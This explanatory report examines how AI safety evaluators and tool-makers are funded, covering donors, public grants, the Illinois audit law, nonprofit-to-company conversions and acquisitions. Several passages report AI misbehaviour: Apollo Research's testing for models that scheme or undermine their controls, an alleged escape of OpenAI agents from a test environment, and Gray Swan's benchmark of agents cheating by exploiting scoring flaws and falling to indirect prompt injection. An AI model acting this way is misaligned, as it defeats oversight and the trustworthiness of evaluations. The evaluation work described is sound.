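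| Donors | Chance of losing any income | Chance that runway falls to ten months or less | Chance of losing all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large donor | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Five independent donors | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| Five donors who hold AI shares | 38% | 19% | 7% |

With five independent donors, a non-profit often has small losses but rarely severe ones. If all five depend on AI shares, the chance of a severe loss is 19%, almost the same as with a single donor, and the non-profit still has to write five applications and five sets of reports. It is more likely to keep some income than it would be with a single donor, because on average one of the five would stay in the crash.

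Donors can also stop giving at the same time for reasons unrelated to the stock market. Small donors often lack the time to judge technical work, so they may take a large donor's support as a sign of quality. If the large donor withdraws, the others may assume that it knows something they don't. For real protection, a non-profit needs donors whose wealth comes from different sources and who judge its work independently. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal-welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The accounts of Epoch and MATS suggest that this is hard to do in practice.

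### Competing with AI companies for staff

The AI companies that make donors rich also drive up researchers' pay. Suppose a non-profit has a two-year grant of $12 million and employs 20 researchers at $300,000 each, including benefits. If AI companies raise their pay and the non-profit has to offer $400,000 to keep its staff, its yearly cost rises from $6 million to $8 million, and the grant runs out after 18 months. If it keeps pay at $300,000, the grant lasts the full two years, but the best researchers may leave.

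Resolution pays much more than non-profits and universities normally do, but it can't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff, which cost those companies no cash. An engineer might be offered similar salaries by a company and a non-profit, but give up several hundred thousand dollars a year in shares by joining the non-profit. Anthropic's listing makes that sacrifice more obvious, since employees can now look up what their shares are worth. The listing may also help non-profits a little, because someone who has sold a large holding can more easily afford a lower salary.

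More donations don't immediately produce more people who can do the work. Kumar Garg, whose non-profit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* asks whether there are enough talented people to put the money to use. Programmes such as MATS train more, but that takes time. If donations double before the number of experienced evaluators grows much, non-profits will bid against one another as well as against AI companies, and part of the new money will go on higher pay for the same people.

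A non-profit that raises salaries during a boom will struggle to lower them afterwards. If AI valuations then fall, its donors may cut their grants within a year, but its salary costs will stay high unless it lays people off. Groups that grow quickly on donations from new AI wealth would be wise to save some of the money before they hire.

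## Can governments, universities or legal requirements pay for the work?

Public money could make a safety group's income steadier, because tax revenue depends less on AI share prices than the wealth of many AI donors does. A government can award grants and contracts, or support a university that builds a tool. It can also pass a law that makes companies pay for the work themselves.

### Grants for new research

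The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs a research fund called the Alignment Project. The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. It had grown to £27 million by the time the Institute announced its first 60 grantees, according to the Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia support the fund, along with philanthropists and companies such as Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of what came in after the launch.

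The Institute received more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects at first, or about one in 13. If those projects received the whole £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000, enough to pay three researchers £75,000 a year each for two years. The actual average is probably lower, because the Institute planned another round.

OpenAI's money creates less of a conflict of interest here than it would in a direct contract. Expert reviewers and a board assess the proposals, so a researcher who finds a flaw in OpenAI's methods doesn't need OpenAI's goodwill to win another grant. The Institute may still want OpenAI to contribute again.

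Grants like these are better for starting work than for keeping a tool running. One went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect more easily. Another went to Stanford researchers who want to make AI model training more predictable. The Institute judged applications partly on innovation, so a team that only wanted to keep an existing detector accurate would have struggled to meet that criterion, even if the fund had covered detection.

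### Contracts with a regulator

The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, buys technical help from outside organisations. Its tender for this help was worth €9.08 million and was split into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the lots each cover one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system.

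A group led by FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The group, which also includes SaferAI and SecureBio, will give the AI Office benchmarks, assessments of leading models, and descriptions of how AI could be misused to create these threats, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. For-profit consultancies can also compete for this work. In February 2026, Technopolis Group announced a project for the AI Office on sociotechnical risks.

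These contracts are fairly small. An average lot is worth about €1.5 million, so six organisations sharing it equally would each get about €250,000 over the life of the contract, which might pay for one or two specialists for a year. But an evaluator can combine several contracts, as SecureBio (2026) has done. It already had an award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it would still have some public income if it lost one government's support.

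A contract with a regulator also avoids the usual conflict of interest, because the customer wants to find out what is wrong with the model. FAR.AI's 10% cap on developers' money doesn't apply to such a contract. However, the public may get no tool. AuftragSelect's copy of the tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, specifies that the new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission. Secrecy protects the tests, as it did with FrontierMath, but it prevents other evaluators from using them.

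### What happened to the CVE list

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme almost lost its funding in April 2025, which showed the risk of relying on one government. Security teams around the world use the programme's list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a standard identifier so that everyone can tell which flaw is being discussed. MITRE, a US non-profit, has long run the programme under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

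MITRE warned that its $57.8 million contract to run the CVE program would expire the next day. CISA used an option to extend it by 11 months that evening, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*. If the contract had lapsed, MITRE would have stopped adding flaws and the website would eventually have closed. The old records would have stayed on GitHub, but they would have been little help against newly discovered flaws.

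CISA later blamed a contracting review for a "brief renewal delay" and pointed out that the service never stopped. The contract included an option to extend, so the danger may have been smaller than it looked. But the programme's users could not have known that, and MITRE was worried enough to warn them.

The funding now seems more secure. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) heard that there would be no "funding cliff" when the extension ended in March. According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), board member Pete Allor said the programme used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget but now had a firm place in it. But the terms are still secret, and MITRE has refused one board member's repeated requests to see the contract.

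Two members of Congress tried to write the programme into law, but the House Rules Committee blocked a vote on their amendment, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). A law would be harder to cancel than a contract, but it could also be harder to adapt. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helps oversee the programme at CISA, warned Congress against detailed rules. A rigid law might hinder changes such as CISA's planned pilot, in which AI companies would assign identifiers to flaws that their own models find.

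Several groups prepared for the possible loss of the US contract. Some board members set up a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme, but it began rethinking its plans once funding looked more secure. The EU's cybersecurity agency runs its own database of flaws, although this still relies on CVE identifiers. More than 530 organisations can already assign the identifiers, so MITRE's staff don't do all of the programme's work, but it still depends on them to coordinate the system.

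An AI safety tool might not get a reprieve so quickly. Security companies and governments everywhere use the CVE list, and their alarm made the threat to it major news in their field. A free deepfake detector with a few hundred regular users could lose its grant without anyone but those users noticing.

### A detector at the University at Buffalo

The DeepFake-o-Meter is a free detector that Siwei Lyu's laboratory runs at the University at Buffalo, in New York State. *DeepFake-o-meter* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version for video, and a larger one followed in 2024. Users upload a file and choose from a list of detectors from several research groups. Each detector separately estimates how likely the file is to be fake.

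The University at Buffalo already had much of what its DeepFake-o-Meter service needs. Graduate students and junior researchers build and study it as part of their work. *DeepFake-o-meter v2.0* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a server with eight Nvidia graphics chips and 18 detectors. The US National Science Foundation and the university's research office support the service, according to the university's article *UB’s DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024). A university can also sign contracts, employ staff and take legal advice, so a professor who wants to run a detector doesn't have to set up a charity first.

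In return, the researchers can collect fakes that people have actually come across online, if users agree to share their files. TrueMedia's most useful legacy was a collection of this kind.

The service is small. Over 115 days in early 2024, 445 people submitted 4,091 tasks, or about 36 a day. Ordinary users are each limited to 30 tasks a day. If each task kept one chip busy for a minute, the server could handle 11,520 tasks a day, enough for 384 people using their full allowance. That is plenty for normal use but could be too little just before an election.

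The University at Buffalo's detector, *DeepFake-o-meter*, was still running in January 2026. Its page carried a request, dated 16 January, for users to fill in a short survey, and Lyu (2026) was still recommending the tool that month. The project had by then lasted almost five years, far longer than TrueMedia's original service.

It is harder to tell whether the detectors are up to date. The university has promised to update them as research advances, but a survey notice shows only that someone was maintaining the website. The software keeps each detector in a container, a package that holds everything the program needs to run, so an old detector can work for years without repairs even as it gets worse at recognising new fakes. Two of the six image detectors in the 2024 version were trained only on pictures from ProGAN, a generator from 2017.

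The tool's page acknowledges this kind of weakness, calling the detectors "research prototypes" and disclaiming responsibility for their mistakes. That is reasonable for a free research project, but an editor deciding whether to broadcast a recording needs more help. Journalists and police often ask Lyu's team to examine files by hand, and the university says the number of requests "can be overwhelming".

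A university rarely has the staff to run a service day and night. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 full-time employees. At $180,000 each, the figure used earlier for a detector company's staff, they would cost $756,000 a year. Few research grants would cover that, and academics usually win promotion by publishing new methods rather than by providing overnight support to newsrooms.

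Students also graduate and leave. Only Lyu is an author of both papers about the tool. Most of the other authors of the 2021 paper worked at a university in China, so the change in authors doesn't mean Buffalo lost a whole team. But that paper's lead author, Yuezun Li, had trained with Lyu and already moved to another university. The tool has probably survived because Lyu stayed. Georgetown will face the same problem with TrueMedia if the few people who know its software leave.

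### A law that creates customers

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, covers companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, these companies must hire an outside auditor every year, so they pay for the scrutiny instead of the state. They include Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

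California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A developer there could therefore use very few. Illinois requires an audit, and a developer that skips it faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. If ten developers each paid $1 million for an annual audit, auditors would earn $10 million a year.

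The fines are small for companies of this size. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer could save money by skipping the first one and paying the fine. It would probably still buy the audit, because publicly breaking a safety law would worry its customers and investors. But the penalty does little to help auditors charge enough for thorough work.

New audit firms also need funding before audits become mandatory. A firm that hired ten people in December 2026, at $300,000 a year each, would spend $3.25 million over the 13 months before any developer had to buy an audit. It would need investors, donors or other clients to cover that.

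### What the auditors will check

The audits may bring evaluators less money than the headlines suggest. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on this framework and related disclosures, and whether its internal controls work. The audit clause does not require the auditor to run its own tests of whether a model could help build a weapon.

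If a developer commits in its framework to testing for biological risks before each release, an auditor could ask for each test's date, results and approval to check that the company ran it. An accounting or consulting firm could do much of this work. But the law requires auditors to have experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of advanced models, so some evaluators may find work as subcontractors.

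An auditor can take any legal form, because the law requires only a competent and independent third party. A company can raise money from investors to prepare for 2028. A charity can sell audits too, but its own rules may restrict this. METR doesn't take AI companies' money, and FAR.AI's cap would limit how many audits it could sell. A charity with AI shares in its reserves, as Epoch AI has, would also need to check which companies it held shares in.

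### Who chooses the auditor?

The Illinois law deals with the most obvious conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must name the staff involved, disclose any conflicts of interest they have and carry the lead auditor's signature.

But the developer still chooses the auditor and negotiates the fee. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, an auditor that writes a harsh report can lose next year's contract. The audit clause doesn't require developers to change auditors after a few years or create an official list of approved firms. It also doesn't mention consulting, which gave Arthur Andersen a reason to please Enron. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may restrict consulting, but it doesn't specify which standards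 apply to AI.

Gujarat's experience suggests that these gaps matter, since auditors there reported much more honestly when factories neither chose nor paid them. Illinois could copy part of that system without spending its own money. The law already makes large developers share the state's cost of administering it. The state could collect audit fees the same way, set a fixed price and assign auditors at random.

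Checking the auditors' work will be difficult. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to read these on its premises without taking notes or copies. The developer then publishes the report with trade secrets and security details removed, and the state receives the redacted version. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found no explicit right for any state body to see the full report. An official who suspected a lenient audit might therefore be unable to see the evidence behind it.

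Demand for audits could spread beyond Illinois. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the law as part of a wider move from requiring companies to describe their safety work to requiring them to prove it, and points to similar audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Members of Congress have circulated a draft federal AI bill that could require audits. Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of its own if the federal audits were at least roughly as strict. A national requirement might therefore replace Illinois's audits rather than double the work, because the same few companies would be buying audits under either law.

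### Public tools and private services

A grant can fund a tool that anyone may use, including people who can't pay for it. A legal requirement makes the companies whose products create the risk pay instead, and that income doesn't depend on a yearly budget. But those companies decide what to buy, and many will choose the cheapest service that satisfies the law.

The detector company in the earlier example had fixed costs of $1.6 million a year. A government could fund a free public detector of that size for three years with $4.8 million, as long as it delivered the money it promised. If it instead required ten large platforms to screen their uploads for deepfakes, and each spent $500,000 a year on the work, detector makers would earn $5 million a year. But that money would pay for checks on the platforms' own uploads, so a local newspaper with a suspicious recording from a private source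 would still have nowhere to send it.

A tax or levy on the industry could pay for the newspaper's detector. The government would collect the money from platforms or AI developers and give it to an independent body, which would choose the detector's maker and could require the maker to serve the public for free. The companies that paid would have good reason to lobby against the levy, and a later government could abolish it. The maker would then need reserves or a second source of income to keep the detector running.

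## What does a safety organisation gain and risk by becoming a company?

A company can sell shares to investors, which a charity can't do. An audit firm that hires staff before Illinois's first audits in 2028, for example, needs money to pay them until then, and investors may provide it in return for shares. Access to this money is one reason some AI safety groups that began as non-profits have set up companies. Elicit, the research assistant that the non-profit Ought was building in 2022, now belongs to a separate company, and in January 2026 the evaluator Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC).

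### The case for becoming a company

Advocates of becoming a company point to how much money investors can provide. Gray Swan, which protects AI systems against attack, raised $40 million in a single round, according to FinTech Global's *Gray Swan raises $40m to secure AI at the frontier* (2026). By comparison, TrueMedia received $3.0 million in gifts in all of 2024. A company whose product sells can also use the income to hire more staff and earn more the next year, without needing a donor's approval.

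A company also learns quickly from its sales whether its work is useful. A customer who gets too many false alarms may complain the same day and cancel within a month. A charity may wait three months to a year for its donors' next decision, and those donors have to guess what users want. Research that nobody uses can continue for years if it impresses grantmakers.

Shares also help a company recruit. An engineer who accepts a lower salary in return for 0.5% of a start-up would receive $500,000 if the company sold for $100 million without issuing more shares first. A charity can raise its salaries but has no shares to offer.

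Some advocates also argue that a government can hardly require businesses to monitor their AI agents until somebody sells a monitor that works. On this view, safety start-ups make later regulation practical, even if they have few customers at first.

A charity that becomes a company mainly gives up tax-deductible donations. Suppose a donor who pays income tax at 37% has $100 of income to give away. A charity can receive the full $100, but a company would receive only the $63 left after tax, so charitable status makes the gift about 59% larger. Suppose also that becoming a company gives a project a 10% chance of growing tenfold and otherwise leaves its size unchanged. Its expected size is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the original, a gain of 90%. The company has the larger expected gain, but only because of the assumed 10% chance, which nobody has measured.

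### What customers don't pay for

A larger organisation does more good only if it keeps working on the right problems, and critics doubt that a company will. A bank that buys an agent monitor wants to stop agents from deleting records or leaking data. It has little reason to fund a study of whether future models will learn to deceive such monitors, because every other bank could read the results for free. If pressure from customers halved the good the company did per dollar, its expected value in the example would fall to 0.95 times the original.

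Donors can distort priorities as well. Researchers may choose topics that appeal to a grantmaker or a prestigious conference, and they have no customers to lose if the work proves useless. Critics reply that most people who donate to AI safety at least want AI to be safer, even if they misjudge how to achieve it, while most customers are buying protection for themselves. A boom in AI philanthropy would also weaken the argument about capital, since charities could grow quickly too.

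A company may keep its best findings secret to stay ahead of rivals. Advocates of the company structure reply that those findings might not exist without the company, and that companies sometimes share what they know. Volvo, for example, let other carmakers use its patented three-point seat belt.

Neither side has much evidence from companies that make safety tools. Both often cite Anthropic, which began with a strong emphasis on safety and now builds some of the world's most capable models. Critics call this change a clear case of mission drift, while defenders think the company's size has made its calls for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance more influential. But Anthropic needs huge sums for computing, so its history is a poor guide for a company that sells an agent monitor.

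### How Apollo Research changed

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It began in 2023 as a project under a fiscal sponsor. It announced its public benefit corporation (PBC) on 20 January 2026, citing growing demand for its research and testing, which it doubted a non-profit could meet (Apollo Research, 2026). It also expected safety to become a large market as businesses throughout the economy adopted AI agents.

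Investors paid for Apollo's new product team. The venture firm 50Y led the seed round, an early sale of shares that helps a start-up build its first product. Nine other investors took part, and others wanted to buy more shares than Apollo was selling. The team's first product monitors AI coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. Apollo's researchers work in a separate part of the organisation. Donors still fund some of their work and part of Apollo's work on AI governance.

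Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had once warned other founders about mixing products with research. A safety group might launch a product only to subsidise its research, then move its best people to the product because it needed the sales to survive. An evaluator might start by testing the most advanced models, where the risks are greatest, and drift towards work for ordinary businesses, which are far more numerous and can pay well. He particularly worried that each step would be easy to justify at the time.

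Suppose a company has 20 researchers who each cost $300,000 a year, and a customer worth $1 million a year asks for a new feature. Building it would take three researchers four months and cost $300,000, but refusing could lose the customer, so the company agrees. Five such requests in a year would take up 60 of its researchers' 240 working months, or a quarter of their research time.

Apollo's arrangement partly addresses this problem because its product is itself meant to reduce risks from AI. Sales and safety should therefore conflict less than if Apollo sold ordinary business software to pay for research. A separate product team also gives researchers some protection from customers' requests. However, Apollo plans to adapt its tools for a broader market after serving the companies at the forefront of AI agents, and this could lead to the drift Hobbhahn described.

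Apollo has kept up its research so far. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes a pilot project in which six Apollo staff work inside OpenAI for four months. They test models during training and internal use, which an evaluator who received only the finished model could not do. They look for attempts by the models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo will publish two reports and has the right to explain what its findings can and can't establish.

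The pilot also shows how Apollo's research and sales could conflict. Companies that develop advanced agents are among the first customers Apollo wants for its monitor, so its researchers may have to criticise a company that its sales staff hope to sign. METR avoids this problem by refusing developers' money. Apollo became a PBC less than a year ago, so its investors have had little time to press for returns.

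### Why the company had to pay the non-profit

The new company bought intellectual property from Apollo's non-profit side at an outside firm's valuation. Apollo had been telling its donors since 2023 that it might become a public benefit corporation. When it announced the change, Apollo had not decided the non-profit's future, but it planned to spend the non-profit's remaining money on purposes such as building up the field of AI evaluation.

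A sale like this has to be at a fair price because a charity's assets must stay in charitable use. Suppose a charity uses donations to build software worth $2 million, and its leaders sell it to their own company for $1. The company's shareholders gain almost $2 million at the public's expense, a private benefit that tax law forbids. If the company pays $2 million instead, the charity loses the software but has $2 million to spend on its mission.

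When a charity sells its tools to a company, the same people may be on both sides of the sale, so an outside valuation is a useful check. But nobody knows how much an early detector or a set of tests will earn, and the price covers only what the charity can legally sell. A team's skills and reputation may be worth more to investors than its code, and the charity gets nothing for them when its staff move to the company.

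A charity could ask for shares instead of cash for its software. If the company were worth $20 million, the charity would get 10% of it for software worth $2 million. That stake would be worth $20 million if the company later sold for $200 million without issuing more shares, and nothing if the company failed. Cash is safer, but the charity would get none of the later gains.

When Luthien, a smaller group that makes safety products for coding agents, announced its own change to a PBC, it had no such sale to arrange because its founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the company from the start. Luthien contacted its donors and dealt with each existing grant separately. It had less choice than Apollo about the change, because the start-up programme it had joined accepted only for-profit companies. It was also still waiting for the IRS to approve tax-deductible donations.

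State attorneys general can examine whether a charity is getting a fair deal. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse OpenAI's reorganisation, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general agreed not to object, partly because OpenAI had given assurances that the deal was financially fair to its non-profit. A state is unlikely to hire an investment bank for a detection charity with six staff, so the charity's donors may have to ask for a valuation themselves.

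### Who can enforce the mission?

Only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public benefit. Apollo's investors would have little reason to sue if the company stopped publishing research and its profits rose as a result.

Apollo has added what it calls mission directors to its board. They must be independent of the company and its funders, and they are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Mission directors will hold the third and sixth seats on the board, which had three seats at the time of the announcement. This gives them a third of the votes on a board of three or six, but only a fifth on a board of five.

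Mission directors can still influence decisions from a minority position. On a board of six, a three-three tie would normally defeat a proposal, so the two mission directors would need only one ally to block it. They also see information that outsiders don't, and if a well-known mission director resigned, it would embarrass the company and warn the public. But they would have little independence if investors could replace them over a single vote, and Apollo didn't explain in its announcement who can remove them.

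Luthien relies on its founders for now. Their shares carry seven votes each, so if every other share has one vote, the founders keep a majority until their holding falls to an eighth of the company:

7x > 1 − x, so x > 1/8

Extra votes let the founders sell most of the company without losing control, but the votes protect the mission only while the founders still care about it. Luthien's charter also allows an outside body to elect a director to guard the mission, but Luthien has postponed that appointment and set no deadline.

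A charity that controls the company could protect the mission for longer, because the charity's directors have a legal duty to the mission and a state official can enforce that duty. OpenAI is by far the largest test of this approach.

### What OpenAI's non-profit kept

OpenAI's original restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, would have left its non-profit with no control over the business. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, OpenAI made 20 concessions, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics. The coalition thought the result still conflicted with OpenAI's charitable mission but called it a substantial improvement on the first plan.

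In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025), Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, argued that the new structure would let OpenAI raise the money its mission required and that the non-profit would grow richer along with the company. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has since become the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

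Besides the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety matters, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets conditions that ordinary PBCs don't face:

- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.
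- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell major assets.
- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker special shares.

California's attorney general can enforce the agreement on the public's behalf, whereas nobody has that role for Apollo's mission. The attorney general can take a dispute over the agreement to court and call on the Foundation to pay for experts to review major changes. Senior managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

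The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, but shareholders can also dismiss them by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation owns 26% of the shares, so if it voted against a dismissal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour (66.7 ÷ 74). If the Foundation sold its stake, it could still appoint directors but would find it much harder to prevent their dismissal.

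The Foundation also has a financial reason to want fast growth, because it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition Not For Private Gain worries that this could influence the safety committee when caution would delay a profitable release. It also regrets that the rule putting the mission first applies only to safety and security. The rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, for example, where the company's interests and the public's may differ just as much.

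Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control of OpenAI "illusory" in a Philadelphia Inquirer article (2025), because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The non-profit's board had tried at least once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back within days after staff and investors objected. The episode supports Weissman's broader point that a legal right to control a company is hard to use against the people who work for it and finance it.

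A year after the restructuring, the *OpenAI Report Card* found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement for independent directors. OpenAI had added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board about six weeks before the deadline. The report card also faulted OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams, but the teams were dissolved over roughly two years, so the restructuring can't explain all of the dissolutions.

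The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was a more serious test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The safety committee's power to stop a release was little help because the models were experimental and had not been released. But the committee is also supposed to oversee how OpenAI develops models, so the attack raises doubts about whether that oversight works.

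The lawsuit names both the Foundation and the company. It relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which can apply to businesses of any legal form. In this case, laws that would also cover an ordinary company may protect the public more than OpenAI's unusual structure does.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared OpenAI with Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, which is an ordinary company, and found that all three ultimately put money before mission when the two conflicted, despite their different structures. However, these companies have unusually high costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company that makes a detector or an agent monitor may need far less from investors, which should leave it freer to refuse them.

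### What happens when a larger company buys the tool?

Venture investors usually expect to sell their shares, often to a larger company that buys the whole start-up. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, counted 426 cybersecurity mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before (Kovacs). The buyer may want the staff or the technology more than the product, and customers have little say.

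| Start-up | What it provided | Buyer | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyte | Software that scanned posts for abuse and spam | Twitter | Twitter cut off customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal |
| OctoAI | Servers for running AI models, including TrueMedia's | Nvidia | The service ended |
| Vercept | An AI agent that operated a computer | Anthropic | Customers had 30 days' notice that it would close |
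| Promptfoo | Software for testing AI applications | OpenAI | OpenAI was recommending it to developers in December 2026 |

Promptfoo is the most relevant case because an AI developer, OpenAI, bought a tool that tests AI. Developers use it to attack their own applications and find weaknesses before anyone else does. Promptfoo had only 23 staff, but Webster and D'Angelo reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that 130,000 developers used it each month and that its customers included more than a quarter of the Fortune 500.

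When OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo in March 2026, it planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, and to keep developing the open-source version. Promptfoo's founders also promised that the tool would continue to support models from other developers. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* added that the software would keep its existing licence. Neither company disclosed the price.

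Promptfoo has outlasted a testing service that OpenAI built itself. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its hosted Evals service and recommended Promptfoo as a replacement, according to *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026). For a month, customers could view their old tests but not change them. Gonzales warned that some might not notice if their tests stopped running, because the automatic process that approves software releases could still approve them.

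Promptfoo's independence is harder to preserve than its availability. A bank that wants to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's may now be using software that OpenAI owns. OpenAI could gain an advantage without rigging a test if its engineers fixed problems with their own models first and let support for rival models fall behind. Because the code is open, customers can inspect the tests, and another group could take over a copy if OpenAI neglected the original, though that group would have to replace much of the work of a 23-person company.

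A safety start-up could guard against an unwelcome sale by giving a charity one special share with a veto over any takeover. OpenAI's Foundation has a similar right over the sale of major assets. Investors will pay less for shares in a company they may not be able to sell, so the veto would cost the founders money. Mission directors offer weaker protection. At Apollo, the other two directors on the original board of three could approve a sale unless the company's rules give its mission director a veto.

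### Why does Gray Swan publish its results for free?

Companies sometimes publish safety research that anyone can use. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in its safety tests. At launch it covered 17 benchmarks and had reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. For this benchmark, Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the results.

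| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated | Is the developer a known Gray Swan customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | Yes |

The list of customers comes from *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, a post by Madrona, one of Gray Swan's investors. Gray Swan gave a customer's model the worst score, so it evidently doesn't shield every paying customer from bad results. It also reported a poor result for Nvidia, its partner in developing 12 new safety tests. One of Nvidia's models was the most vulnerable in a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. There was a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks on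 the model would succeed, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the launch.

Gray Swan has a closer tie to OpenAI, whose model came first in the cheating test. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the restructuring agreement named Kolter as the first chair of its safety committee. The ranking may well be right despite this tie, but outsiders can't easily check it, because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Gray Swan could reassure readers by letting an independent evaluator rerun a random sample, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

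Gray Swan told reporters that it pays for the public tests itself and decides what to publish. Part of the return comes from its Arena, a series of public contests in which people try to make AI models misbehave. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes and collected 8.5 million conversations, or about 12 cents in prizes for each. The contests provide attacks for its tests, and Madrona says they also make the paid product more effective. A charity could run the same contests, but it would need donors to pay for them.

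The tracker also advertises Gray Swan's expertise to companies that are choosing a model and may want protection for it. Madrona reported that Gray Swan's yearly subscription income had grown more than tenfold in two quarters, though a young company can do that from a very low starting point. Gray Swan also has a partnership with Snowflake that lets Snowflake's business customers use Gray Swan's protection within its data platform. If the tracker cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 5% of the $40 million Gray Swan raised from investors.

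A company can pay for free research this way as long as the research helps it sell something. Gray Swan has a reason to publish tests of prompt injection because it sells protection against such attacks. It would have less reason to publish a long study of a risk that none of its products address. A large customer could also threaten to leave over a bad score, and the public might never learn of the threat.

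A new owner of Gray Swan could close its tracker, as Twitter closed Smyte's service after buying the company. The published results would remain available, because Gray Swan lets anyone reuse its charts and their data with credit. But outsiders couldn't test the next model in the same way, because they don't have the private test questions.
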